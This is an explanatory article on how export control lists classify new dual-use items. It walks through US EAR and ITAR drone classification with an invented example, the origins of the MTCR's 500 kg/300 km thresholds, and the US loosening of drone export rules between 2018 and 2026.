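# Fitting new dual-use technologies into export control categories built for older ones: drones, encryption, AI chips and model weights

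## How export control lists work and how a new item is placed on them

Export controls are laws that require people and companies to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments use them mainly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from rivals and embargoed states. In most systems, officials publish a list describing the items that need permission, often using numbers such as a range, speed or key length, and exporters compare their products with the descriptions. Many listed items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses.

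An export control list describes the technology that existed when it was written. When something new arrives, officials and companies usually place it first in an existing category, which may fit poorly. Large unmanned aircraft, for example, came under rules for missiles, and encryption software under rules for arms. In January 2025 the United States extended its dual-use list to AI model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. US lists were central to most of these cases, so it helps to understand the US system first.

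### Two lists under two departments

The Commerce Control List covers dual-use items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains it under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Military items go on the US Munitions List, which the State Department administers under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). That list is based on the Arms Export Control Act, under which the President designates "defense articles", according to BIS's *What is a Commodity Jurisdiction request*.

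The two laws have different defaults. Arms sales are an instrument of foreign policy, and the State Department expects to approve each one. *General Policies and Processes*, part of the department's regulations in the eCFR (the government's online compilation of federal rules), requires approval for every export of a defense article unless an exemption applies. It also requires manufacturers of defense articles to register with the department, even if they never export. Dual-use trade is ordinary commerce that the government restricts in part, and an item can fall under the EAR and still go to most of the world without a license.

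Where both lists might describe an item, the Munitions List takes precedence. The Commerce Control List has separate entries for military items (the "600 series") and spacecraft items that were once on the Munitions List. These entries take precedence over the ordinary commercial ones.

Many entries on the US control list come from international agreements. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, are voluntary groups of governments that agree on common lists. Neither group's decisions bind an exporter until a member government writes them into its own law. BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2018), for example, added to US rules the changes that MTCR members had agreed on in Dublin in October 2017. The United States also creates entries on its own. In the encryption category, entries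 such as 5A002 come from Wassenaar, while the United States alone decides entries such as 5A992.c.

### What counts as an export

Shipping a crate or sending a file abroad is an export. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* also includes in its definition the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to that person's country. A release can happen in conversation or through an inspection that reveals the technology. Releasing object code, the machine-readable form of a program, is not a deemed export.

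The two departments use different rules to decide which country is that person's. Commerce considers only the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the State Department counts every country where the person has ever held citizenship and any where they hold permanent residency.

US rules also apply to goods after they leave the country. Sending a US item from one foreign country to another is a "reexport" and may need its own license. A foreign-made product can also fall under the EAR if controlled US content exceeds 25 percent of its value (10 percent for embargoed destinations, and no minimum for some items), or if its maker used specified US technology.

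### One entry taken apart

Each entry on the Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The entry for civilian drones is 9A012. The 9 stands for aerospace and propulsion, one of ten broad categories, and the A stands for the equipment product group, as opposed to software or technology.

The item description comes next. It covers non-military unmanned aerial vehicles that can fly under control beyond the operator's "natural vision", which a technical note defines as unaided human sight, with or without corrective lenses. The parameters then narrow the entry. In the version that BIS printed in the Federal Register (2026) in January, it covered drones that could stay up for at least 30 minutes and cope with gusts of 25 knots, along with every drone that could stay up for an hour. A second note specifies that endurance is calculated for a standard atmosphere at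 sea level in zero wind, which prevents manufacturers from choosing conditions that give the result they want.

BIS (2026) replaced those numbers in August, dropping the wind test and setting the endurance threshold for national security controls at three hours. Drones with less endurance are now in paragraph 9A012.a.1, and those with more are in 9A012.a.2. Other paragraphs cover drones of any endurance that carry certain thermal cameras, lasers, radars or navigation sensors.

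The entry then gives its reasons for control, and these decide which destinations need a license. Each reason points to a column of the Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons. Three apply to civilian drones:

- **Anti-terrorism** covers the whole entry. By the account of the law firm WSGR, a drone with only this reason needs no license except for Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Russia and the sanctioned regions of Ukraine, provided that the buyer and the use are acceptable.
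- **National security** applies at three hours or more, or with a listed sensor. It brings in a license requirement for every country but Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.
- **Missile technology** applies once a drone can fly 300 km, whatever it carries.

When an export needs a license, officials decide whether to grant it under a review policy, which sits in a separate part of the regulations and can change while the item's list entry stays the same. In January 2021, BIS moved some large, slow drones from a policy of denial to case-by-case review. BIS told exporters in its *UAV Policy FAQs* that neither the ECCN nor the license requirement had changed.

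Finally, license exceptions let exporters ship a listed item without an individual license if they meet stated conditions. The most important one for drones is Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers exports to a group of close partners and requires notifications and reports. Since January, exporters have been able to use it for civilian drones controlled for missile-technology reasons, as long as the drones cannot carry 500 kg for 300 km.

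### The order of questions, with an invented product

Suppose a firm in Ohio makes the Plover, a fixed-wing drone for surveying farmland. It can fly beyond the operator's sight for two and a half hours at 72 km/h, a range of 180 km, and carries an ordinary daylight camera. A mapping company in Brazil wants to buy ten.

**Has the firm published it?** Under the publication exclusion, the EAR generally do not cover information and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. Posting on a public website is enough, and so is a paid subscription open to anyone. The firm offers its flight-planning program as a free download, so the program falls outside the EAR. The aircraft is still covered because the exclusion never applies to physical goods. Published encryption code must meet extra conditions to be excluded, and files that a machine can use directly to make a gun frame stay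 under control even on an open website.

**Is it on the Munitions List?** The firm checks whether the Plover matches any description in the aircraft category, including the catch-all paragraphs for things "specially designed" for military items. Under the eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*, an article can also qualify if it performs as well as a listed one. The buyer's intended use alone does not decide whether an article qualifies, so a listed weapon sight bought for a museum is still a defense article. A listed part also stays under State Department control when it is built into a civilian product. The Plover matches nothing on the list and contains no listed parts.

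To check whether a Commerce entry describes the Plover, the exporter follows BIS's *Commerce Control List Order of Review*, which starts with the 600 series. Entry 9A610 in that series covers military aircraft that the Munitions List omits. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, BIS wants a drone reviewed for this entry if its maker added even one feature for a military customer that a civilian version would lack. The Plover has no such feature, so the exporter moves on to the ordinary entries and stops at 9A012.a.1, where anti-terrorism is the only reason for control. Exporting the drone to Brazil therefore requires no license. Before August 13, 2026, the same aircraft fell under the one-hour rule and did need a license.

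**Does an end-use or end-user rule apply anyway?** An item that no entry describes is designated EAR99, and most EAR99 items can be exported without a license. But rules about customers and uses apply to EAR99 items as well as listed ones. If the order had come from China, the firm would have had to establish that it was not for a military user or use. BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter saying that a named item or transaction now needs a license, even if no published entry requires one. The Brazilian sale raises none of these problems, so the firm can ship the drones.

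Small changes to the aircraft would have changed the answer.

| Version of the Plover | Entry | Reasons for control | License for Brazil? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built: 2.5 hours, 180 km | 9A012.a.1 | Anti-terrorism | No |
| Larger battery: 3.5 hours, 252 km | 9A012.a.2 | National security, anti-terrorism | Yes |
| Larger still: 4.5 hours, 324 km | 9A012.a.2 | National security, missile technology, anti-terrorism | Yes |
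| As built, with a listed thermal camera | 9A012, sensor paragraphs | National security, anti-terrorism | Yes |
| As built, with a feature added for an army | 9A610.a, if "specially designed" | National security, regional stability, anti-terrorism, UN embargoes | Yes |

The firm also needs a license to show the Plover's unpublished design data to some of its own employees. If an engineer in Ohio has Iranian citizenship as their most recent and is not a US permanent resident, showing them the data counts as a deemed export to Iran. The firm could show the same data to a Brazilian colleague without a license.

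### Who can settle or change a classification

In most cases the exporter classifies its own product and bears the risk of being wrong. If unsure, it can ask BIS for a commodity classification, but that classification is not a ruling that the item falls under Commerce's jurisdiction.

A company that is unsure which department controls its product can ask the State Department to decide by filing a commodity jurisdiction request. The company submits information on the product's form, function, performance and design history. The State Department consults Defense and Commerce and, where appropriate, industry. It must give a preliminary response within 10 working days, and if it hasn't decided after 45 days, the applicant can ask for faster handling. An applicant can appeal an unfavorable decision twice, both times within the State Department. The department expects about 300 requests, at roughly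 four hours' work each, according to PolicyRisk's *State Dept. Asks Feedback on Export Product Reviews* (2026). A company can also use this procedure to argue that an item should leave the Munitions List, but the department must give Congress 30 days' notice before removing anything, according to the eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction*.

Agencies must issue a rule to change an entry, but they can do so quickly. The 2018 act exempts BIS from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and invite comments first. The January drone rule took effect on January 20, 2026, and BIS accepted comments until February 19. It received 13, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes as broadly supportive. The August rule went further in the same direction. Both departments also have categories for items that no other entry yet describes. The Munitions List has Category XXI, for articles that give a critical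 military or intelligence advantage, and Commerce has a temporary series of entries with numbers such as 0A521.

Congress can override both departments by statute, as it did with commercial satellites. Regime members can amend a shared entry by consensus, and each government then has to adopt the change. Courts have played a smaller part, at least on the military side, where State Department decisions cannot be challenged under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for suing federal agencies. A plaintiff can still argue that an agency has exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution.

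A trade association is a group funded by companies in one industry to represent them to government. It can file comments on a rule, give technical evidence when officials consult industry, or lobby Congress to pass a law.

### Three assumptions that a new item can break

When regulators put an item in a category, they assume that it resembles the items already there in the way that matters, even if it differs in other ways. Crop-spraying drones are farm machines, but BIS controls them for missile-technology reasons if their spraying system holds more than 20 liters, because an aircraft that can spread pesticide could also spread a chemical or biological agent.

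The category may also assume that some number separates dangerous items from harmless ones. The ability to fly for half an hour in a strong wind once suggested a capable aircraft. By January 2026, BIS had conceded that controls "have not kept pace" with a commercial market where foreign suppliers widely sold comparable drones. A number also measures only one characteristic of an item. BIS kept the stricter controls on drones with sensitive sensors because a buyer could otherwise order a cheap model with a short flight time and remove the camera.

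The definition of an export assumes that someone foreign obtains the item or at least learns how it works. This is hard to apply to internet services. BIS had to write a special provision so that a company storing properly encrypted files on most foreign servers would not be exporting them. AI models are harder still, because a user abroad can send a question and receive an answer without obtaining the weights. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a 2026 Harvard Law Review essay on a Commerce order to the AI developer Anthropic, argues that treating such an exchange as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch".

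A wrong number is the easiest of these problems to correct, and BIS rewrote the drone entry twice in seven months. The definition of "export" is harder to change because every entry on the list depends on it.

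## Classification by range and payload: why large drones count as missiles

The 300 km range threshold that brought the largest version of the Plover under export controls comes from the MTCR, whose members set it in the 1980s with ballistic missiles in mind. Their list puts a propeller-driven surveillance aircraft in the same entry as a cruise missile if the aircraft can carry a heavy enough payload far enough.

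### Where 500 kg and 300 km came from

Early in the Cold War, governments shared missiles with friendly countries much as they shared other arms. The United States helped India, Brazil and Pakistan with rocket research. After the 1973 Middle East war, Henry Kissinger was willing to give Israel Pershing missiles in return for a peace treaty with Egypt.

Attitudes to the spread of missiles hardened in the late 1970s, according to Tom Karako's CSIS essay *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*. South Korea, Taiwan and Libya tested missiles, Iraq tried to buy rocket stages from Italy, and the Soviet Union sold Scud ballistic missiles across the Middle East. In November 1982 the Reagan administration made it US policy to hinder the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Talks with allies followed, and seven governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in April 1987.

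Karako describes the decision as a choice between analogies. Officials chose to treat a missile more like the nuclear warhead it might carry than like a conventional weapon such as a fighter aircraft.

The numbers came from a Pentagon working group that met in June 1983. Richard Speier, an official who helped design the regime, recorded its reasoning in a history that CSIS quotes:

- **Payload:** A staff member at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg. The group settled on 500 kg.
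- **Range:** The group looked at Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread. A launcher placed well behind the front line would need about 300 km to reach targets well beyond it.
- **Accuracy:** A 20-kiloton bomb aimed at a spread-out city would do significantly less damage if it missed by more than about 10 km.

Members left accuracy out of the definition of a complete missile but kept it in the entry for guidance systems. That entry covers any guidance set accurate to within 3.33 percent of range, which is 10 km at a range of 300 km.

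### How the text measures a drone

The drone entry in the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) covers "complete unmanned aerial vehicle systems (including cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones)" that can deliver a payload of at least 500 kg over a range of at least 300 km. Grouping drones with missiles made sense in 1987 because the two had much in common, as the think tank CNAS (2017) pointed out, and many drones were targets that flew one-way missions.

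The entry applies to anything "capable of" this performance. The Annex defines that phrase to include equipment nobody has configured or modified for the purpose. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the entry by showing that it designed the aircraft to watch coastlines.

The MTCR guidelines, the short policy document that accompanies the Annex, apply to delivery systems "other than manned aircraft", so crewed aircraft are outside the regime whatever their payload. An aircraft comes under the rules once someone converts it to fly without a pilot, and the Annex lists software for making the conversion. The L-29, a Czech training jet, came under the MTCR when Iraq converted it into a drone that could in theory fly more than 600 km.

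Members defined "range" and "payload" only in 2002. Range is the greatest distance that the aircraft can cover in stable flight with full tanks, at its most fuel-efficient speed and altitude, in a standard atmosphere without wind. Two further rules make the figure larger than an operator might expect:

- **The distance is one-way.** A drone that can fly 200 km out and 200 km back has a range of 400 km, because an attacker would not need it to return.
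- **Outside limits do not count.** If the operator loses radio contact at 150 km but the fuel would last for 1,000 km, the range is 1,000 km.

Payload is everything the aircraft carries that does not keep it flying. For a reconnaissance drone, it includes cameras, data recorders, recovery parachutes and any mounts that can be removed without weakening the airframe. This equipment counts because a buyer could replace it with a warhead of the same weight.

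Governments must also consider whether a buyer could trade range for payload. An aircraft that carries 450 kg for 600 km appears to fall short of the payload limit, but it would meet the definition if its operator could replace 50 kg of fuel with cargo and still fly 300 km. Speier, the official who recorded the 1983 meeting, and the missile specialist Dennis Gormley gave these figures for India's Lakshya target drone in *Controlling Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Gormley and Speier, 2003). They also noted a weakness in the new definitions, because members had agreed that the exporting government alone would determine an aircraft's range.

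### Category I and Category II

A drone that meets both limits is in Category I, where the guidelines set "a strong presumption to deny" any export, whatever its purpose. A government may approve an export only on "rare occasions". It must first obtain binding assurances from the buyer's government and must take responsibility for ensuring that the buyer uses the drone only as stated. Until further notice, members will not authorize the export of factories for Category I systems.

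Category II contains everything else in the Annex. Members review these exports case by case, considering the buyer's missile and space programs, the stated use and the risk that terrorists will get the item. In 1993 they added every unmanned aircraft with a range of 300 km or more, whatever its payload, because a chemical or biological weapon can weigh much less than a nuclear one. The 20-liter rule for crop sprayers, described earlier, is also in Category II and applies at any range.

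The presumption of denial still applies to a Category II item if a government judges that the buyer intends to use it to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

### The test on real aircraft

The MQ-1 Predator and MQ-9 Reaper are armed drones made by the US company General Atomics. The table applies the test to U.S. Air Force specifications for the Predator and to those in the Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*. An aircraft's maximum take-off weight minus its empty weight is the weight available for fuel and payload combined.

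| | MQ-1 Predator | MQ-9 Reaper |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum take-off weight | 1,020 kg | 4,760 kg |
| Empty weight | 512 kg | 2,223 kg |
| Available for fuel and payload | 508 kg | 2,537 kg |
| Published payload | 204 kg | 1,701 kg |
| Full fuel load | 302 kg | 1,814 kg |
| Published range | about 1,240 km | about 1,850 km |
| Fuel it can carry with a 500 kg payload | 8 kg | 1,814 kg (full) |
| Estimated range with a 500 kg payload | about 33 km | about 1,850 km |
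| Category | II | I |

The estimates assume that fuel use is proportional to distance and that the airframe could hold the load. On these assumptions, a Predator could carry at most about 435 kg for 300 km. Assuming more generously that a full tank lasts 24 hours at cruising speed raises this to about 480 kg, still below the 500 kg limit. The Reaper can take off with 500 kg and a full tank and have 223 kg to spare.

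Published ranges are a rough guide because they need not follow the MTCR's method. For a Reaper with the same fuel capacity and payload, an older U.S. Air Force sheet lists a range of 3,682 miles, more than three times the newer figure, though the drone falls in Category I with either range.

Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, lists the Predator with the Reaper and Northrop Grumman's Global Hawk as drones that would benefit when the United States relaxed its treatment of some Category I exports. But by its published weights, the original Predator was already in Category II. In 2003 Gormley and Speier described the Predator line as "growing over the Category I threshold", while General Atomics was developing the larger model that became the Reaper.

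Weapons affect a drone's classification only as part of its payload. A Reaper without its missiles is still in Category I, and so is the Global Hawk, a surveillance aircraft. The Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish drone that fires guided munitions, is in Category II. Its maker, Baykar, gives its payload as 150 kg.

Speed doesn't affect the classification either. Gormley and Speier reported that the BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India and Russia were developing together, could carry 200 kg for 300 km. That range and payload put it in Category II, where the standard is more lenient than the one for the Reaper, a propeller-driven drone that cruises at 230 mph.

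### Whether a slow, reusable drone is a missile

Christopher Ford, who led nonproliferation policy at the State Department during the first Trump administration, argued that the definition no longer identified the dangerous aircraft. Many modern drones met it, Ford wrote in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020), but posed nothing like the nuclear threat that the regime was meant to prevent. A government with a nuclear weapon would more likely put it on a high-performance cruise missile than on a slow surveillance aircraft. Ford wanted members to distinguish the two by speed, with a threshold of 800 km/h.

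Some evidence supports this view. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) notes that reports by the research organization RAND in 2014 and 2018 played down the risk that buyers would convert drones into cruise missiles, and found it unclear whether any country was acquiring drones for that purpose. But there is at least one precedent. According to Gormley and Speier, Iraq had a program in the 1980s to turn an Italian drone, the Mirach 600, into a cruise missile.

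Gormley and Speier also gave two reasons a slow aircraft could be dangerous. Some air-defense radars filter out slow objects near the ground to avoid overloading their displays. A slow aircraft is also better at spreading germs. Perhaps 10 percent of a liquid anthrax payload would survive the impact of an Iraqi-style ballistic missile, while a drone in steady flight could spray nearly all of its tank. They estimated that a converted L-29 would be 15 times as effective as a ballistic missile for this purpose.

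These points also apply to small drones, so they support the Category II controls more than the 500 kg line. For large drones, Gormley and Speier argued instead that an aircraft with that much capacity can carry a nuclear weapon, or enough chemical or biological agent that an attacker need not worry much about the weather. It can also use some of the capacity for decoys, or for extra fuel to approach low and from an unexpected direction. Both sides accept that a Reaper could lift a crude warhead, but they disagree about whether anyone would choose to deliver one that way. There have been few cases to learn from.

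The other objection is that an exception for large drones would also affect how members treated missiles. Advocates of looser rules said that large drones were taking over the work of crewed aircraft. Drawing on some 22 years of work on the regime and on US missile policy, Van Diepen (2018) pointed out in *Remarks for CNS-ACA MTCR 30th Year Event* that the same was true of missiles. China was already using large numbers of conventionally armed ballistic missiles for jobs that militaries commonly give to aircraft. An exception for drones might also set a precedent. Gormley and Speier had warned in 2003 that satellite launch rockets would probably be next, since their technology is interchangeable with that of long-range missiles.

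Later events at least partly fit the warning. Karako argued in 2025 that the United States should presume approval when close allies want long-range missiles, and criticized the government for relaxing its rules only for drones. *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* (Wilson and Swope, 2025) describes US guidance that by then already allowed more flexible review of some missiles and space rockets for selected partners. The earlier exception for drones may have made these steps easier to propose, but the war in Ukraine had also increased allies' demand for missiles.

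How much a precedent matters depends on how well the regime was working. Cruise missiles spread despite it. *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Alberque and Wright, 2021) reports that the number of countries with cruise missiles had grown from three in 1987 to 23, and that one armed group also had them. The record on ballistic missiles is better. Karako, though critical of the regime, credits it with slowing or reversing Scud-type programs from Iraq to Brazil.

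Several proposals would separate drones from missiles without relying on speed. Wilson and Swope suggest that members might exclude drones, as they do crewed aircraft. Gormley and Speier preferred to keep the rules but outlined an exception as a last resort. It would cover drones that are designed to be recovered and reused and are not designed to carry weapons. The buyer would also have to install a full ground system to control the drones and analyze their data, which would make each purchase so expensive that a buyer could afford fewer drones than cruise missiles.

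They thought selling flights was safer than selling aircraft. The supplier would own and operate the drone, and the customer would direct it and receive the pictures. An Israeli company was already selling surveillance to the Israeli Air Force by the hour this way. But customers would probably learn things useful for building cruise missiles, and a contractor flying a drone over a war zone might legally become a combatant.

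### Who sold large drones instead

Ford also argued that the rules let suppliers outside the regime take over the market, because they could sell similar aircraft with less scrutiny. The main suppliers in this debate have different relationships to the MTCR.

| Supplier | MTCR status | Exports |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Member | Category I drones to France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom |
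| Turkey | Member | Bayraktar drones, including those Ukraine was flying in February 2022 |
| China | Not a member; agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines | Category I drones, according to press and expert reports |
| Israel | Not a member; follows the guidelines voluntarily | Surveillance drones, including Herons for India |
| United Arab Emirates | Not a member | Category I drones, according to press and expert reports; its government denied making or exporting any |

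Ford's argument is strongest for China. According to Kimball, Washington had refused requests from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates for drones with large payloads. All four countries that the Congressional Research Service lists as buyers of US Category I drones belong to the regime. Governments outside the regime had reason to look elsewhere, and Karako notes that Chinese drones come without the restrictions on use that the United States imposes.

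Turkey's success is harder to explain this way, because Turkey belongs to the regime and the TB2 is too small for Category I. Karako blames the MTCR for Ukraine flying Turkish drones rather than American ones when Russia invaded in 2022, but the presumption of denial would not have applied to an American drone of the same size. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, told reporters in 2020 that buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones anyway. In her view, relaxing the Category I rules would not win back markets that China and Israel already dominated.

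US practice may explain some of the difference between suppliers. The guidelines leave each export decision to the government concerned, and Wilson and Swope say that Washington had long treated the presumption of denial as a "policy of denial", even for close allies. They add that other members never read it so strictly.

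## Reinterpretation without amendment: how the United States loosened its drone rules

The MTCR still puts a drone in Category I if it can carry 500 kg for 300 km. Until 2020 the US government refused almost every foreign request for such a drone, and it now reviews these requests much as it reviews requests for an F-16. The United States first asked the other members to change the rules, and when they did not agree, it changed how it applied them.

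| Date | Legal lever | Effect on Category I drones |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 to October 2019 | Proposed change to MTCR rules, which needs consensus | None, because members did not agree |
| July 2020 | Presidential decision using "national discretion" | Case-by-case review below 800 km/h |
| January 2021 | Commerce Department regulation | Same review for drones on the Commerce Control List |
| January 2025 | National security memorandum | More room to approve any Category I system for selected partners |
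| September 2025 | State Department review policy | Military drones reviewed like crewed fighter aircraft |
| January and August 2026 | Commerce Department regulations | None: new license exceptions stop at 500 kg and 300 km |

### The proposal that failed

The United States first raised the issue in a white paper at the MTCR's 2017 plenary, and in March 2018 it presented a specific proposal at a meeting of the regime's technical experts. According to the Congressional Research Service, members would have treated drones below a certain maximum speed as Category II under the proposal. The Annex had no method for determining a drone's speed, so the proposal supplied one. It also defined "cruise missile", because cruise missiles would keep their existing treatment, as would drone factories and the technology for developing and producing complete systems.

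A month later the Trump administration announced a new national policy on drone exports, replacing the Obama administration's 2015 policy. According to a US government fact sheet, the new policy applied to every transfer of a US drone, whether on the Munitions List or the Commerce Control List. Washington needed other governments to carry out only one part of the policy through the MTCR, the speed proposal.

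According to Ford, US negotiators adjusted the proposal several times in response to other members' concerns. They presented a revised version at the October 2019 plenary in Auckland, New Zealand, and again failed to get consensus. A few of the 35 members could have blocked the change, so the failure does not show how widespread the opposition was.

### National discretion

On July 24, 2020, President Trump decided, without waiting for agreement, to treat Category I drones that could not exceed 800 km/h as Category II. A White House statement said he would "invoke our national discretion" because more than two years of talks had failed to produce "this overdue reform".

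The argument for acting alone was that the MTCR guidelines discourage Category I exports but do not forbid them. Governments normally overcome the presumption of denial for one sale at a time, after examining the buyer, but the President overcame it in advance for a whole class of aircraft. The drones remained Category I items in the Annex, and because the guidelines are voluntary, no treaty or statute prevented the change.

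The presumption of denial had in effect blocked most international sales of the Reaper and the Global Hawk, according to *Trump admin officially makes it easier to export military drones* (Mehta and Insinna, 2020). Both drones fly slower than 800 km/h, so the new policy made both easier to export. The Biden administration kept the policy.

### Why speed, and what the threshold leaves out

Speed can distinguish a large surveillance drone from a cruise missile, but range and payload cannot, because the drone has plenty of both. The Reaper cruises at about 370 km/h, while the US Tomahawk cruise missile flies at about 880 km/h. A threshold of 800 km/h falls between them, although much closer to the missile's speed.

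Commerce added an argument about how people used the aircraft to Ford's argument about nuclear delivery. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), the slower drones were common in surveillance and had growing commercial uses unrelated to delivering weapons of mass destruction. Under the rule, cruise missiles, hypersonic vehicles and advanced uncrewed combat aircraft would still face particular restraint.

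The presumption of denial still applies to a slow drone if the buyer wants it to deliver such weapons or might divert it to that use. This partly answers the objection about spreading germs, but it depends on officials knowing the buyer's intentions, which the original rule did not require.

The Congressional Research Service considered it unclear how the speed test affects proliferation. Faster vehicles generally deliver weapons more effectively, but that does not establish how much danger the slower ones still pose.

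### The January 2021 rule

The President's decision took effect as policy, but exporters of dual-use drones follow the EAR. BIS amended those regulations on January 12, 2021, in the last days of the administration. It added a note to section 742.5, which sets out how officials review applications for items controlled for missile-technology reasons. It did not change the list entries.

Under the note, a drone that meets the Category I thresholds but has a "maximum true airspeed" below 800 km/h "will not be subject to a policy of denial". True airspeed is an aircraft's speed relative to the air around it, so a tailwind does not increase it. The note does not specify an altitude or weight at which to measure it, although the 2018 proposal included a method for determining speed.

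Officials must ask whether the drone will support weapons of mass destruction or military activities contrary to US national security, and whether someone might divert it to such a use. The same review applies when missile-related export controls cover parts or technology for these drones, even if a foreign company makes the aircraft.

The immediate effect was small. BIS expected only 20 more license applications a year, partly because few commercial US drones could carry so much so far. The aircraft in the news, the Reaper and the Global Hawk, are military items under the State Department's jurisdiction, so the President's policy, not the Commerce regulation, affected their export.

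BIS issued the rule without inviting public comment, so there was no formal opportunity for companies to argue for a higher speed or for opponents to argue against the change.

### From missile to fighter aircraft

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 28, which gave officials more discretion to approve Category I exports to certain partners case by case. Karako argues in the CSIS essay that the memorandum went further than the 2020 decision in one respect, because it covered missiles as well as drones. But it kept the presumption of denial and still excluded help with production facilities. By autumn 2025 Karako could not tell whether officials had meaningfully applied it.

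Under the second Trump administration, the State Department adopted a new policy of reviewing requests for drones much as it reviewed requests for crewed fighter aircraft. It told key congressional committees about the policy on September 3, 2025, and announced it publicly on September 15.

This reversed the decision officials had made in the early 1980s to treat drones like missiles rather than piloted aircraft. An F-16 can carry far more than 500 kg well beyond 300 km, but the MTCR does not cover it because it has a pilot. Officials would now ask the same questions about selling a Reaper as about selling an F-16.

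Those questions come from the US Conventional Arms Transfer Policy, which applies to arms sales generally. Officials consider national security, regional stability, human rights, compliance with the law of war, and the risk of misuse or diversion, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. Department of State Eases Military Drone Export Review Policy* (2025). The policy did not change the Munitions List or the ITAR. The list still marks military drones with a range of 300 km or more as MTCR items, and few ITAR exemptions apply to items with that mark.

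It is unclear what this added for the Reaper, which had qualified for case-by-case review since 2020. One explanation, from Karako, is that the first Trump administration had left the State Department's nonproliferation offices to write the detailed guidance, and the resulting process added delays and conditions. If so, the 2020 decision removed the presumption of denial but left a slow review in place. A column in Aviation Week's *Weekly Debrief* had called the 2020 decision "An MTCR Change Without Substance".

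The 2025 policy may have made a bigger difference for fast drones. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Stone and Catchpole, 2025) named Kratos, Anduril and General Atomics as companies that would benefit. Kratos and Anduril both build jet-powered combat drones, which the 2021 rule had singled out for restraint. But the State Department did not specify which models qualified, and the National Law Review listed the technical limits among the questions still open.

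Accounts also differ on whether the policy took drones out of the MTCR. Karako writes that Washington would no longer consider drone transfers under the regime, and Stone and Catchpole write that the change let Washington "sidestep" the agreement. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes the State Department's fact sheet, which called the regime "an important component of U.S. national security policy". The drones legally remain on the MTCR list and the United States is still a member, but in practice the regime's central instruction for Category I no longer decides whether they are exported.

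### The Saudi request and the changes of 2026

Saudi Arabia had asked for more than 100 MQ-9s in the spring of 2025. Stone and Catchpole reported that the new policy "unlocks" the sale, which could form part of a $142 billion arms deal announced that May. It is unclear whether the sale has gone ahead. In September 2026 the State Department approved a possible sale of F-35 fighters to the kingdom, according to Reuters' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026). That approval suggests that Washington is now willing to sell Saudi Arabia very advanced aircraft, but it is weak evidence about the drone policy because the MTCR never covered crewed fighters.

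The presumption of denial was not the only obstacle to drone sales. Kuramitsu notes that in September 2025 the United States was still not selling or donating large drones to Ukraine because officials feared that Russia might capture the technology. Reviewing drones like fighter aircraft does not address that concern.

The two Commerce rules of 2026 carried out a June 2025 executive order, "Unleashing American Drone Dominance". They mostly helped smaller aircraft. BIS estimated in the Federal Register that the January rule would reduce license applications by about 30 a year. The August rule extended License Exception STA to some military drones on the Commerce Control List. The exception still excludes drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026).

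The old thresholds still matter. Before 2020, they marked the aircraft that the United States would almost never export. Under Commerce Department rules, aircraft that meet them now need an individual license even for close allies, which is a much milder restriction.

The August rule also tightened some controls. Drones with less than half an hour's endurance had often been outside entry 9A012, but WSGR notes that the entry now covers those that can fly beyond the operator's sight. These drones need no license for most countries, though a seller dealing with China or Venezuela must check more carefully for military users.

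A White House defense-industrial strategy published in August 2026 left open the possibility of further easing missile-technology limits for the closest US allies, according to *США намерены упростить экспортный контроль за вооружениями* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The article says the strategy's aim is a "balanced approach" that would still keep advanced military technology from potential adversaries.

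China has meanwhile revised its own controls. From November 18, 2026, exporters need licenses for certain drones, drone engines, autopilots and related technology, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). The commerce ministry cited nonproliferation obligations among its reasons and said it would approve applications that met the requirements. Washington had used China's earlier exports as one of its main arguments for loosening its own rules. The licensing requirement makes it less accurate to describe China as an unrestricted supplier, though China may still approve sales to buyers the United States once refused.

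### What the drone industry wanted and got

American drone makers had wanted looser rules for years. *Trump Eases Restrictions On Armed Drone Sales Abroad* (Tucker and Weisgerber, 2020) reported the companies' complaint that US regulations had allowed China to sell copycat drones to American allies. Mehta and Insinna described the 2020 decision as "long sought by the defense industry".

It is unclear from phrases like these who did the persuading. The industry has several trade associations, including the Aerospace Industries Association, the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International and the National Defense Industrial Association. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, also had reasons to lobby alone, since it stood to gain much more from the 2020 decision than the typical association member. A company selling small survey drones, for example, gained almost nothing until 2026.

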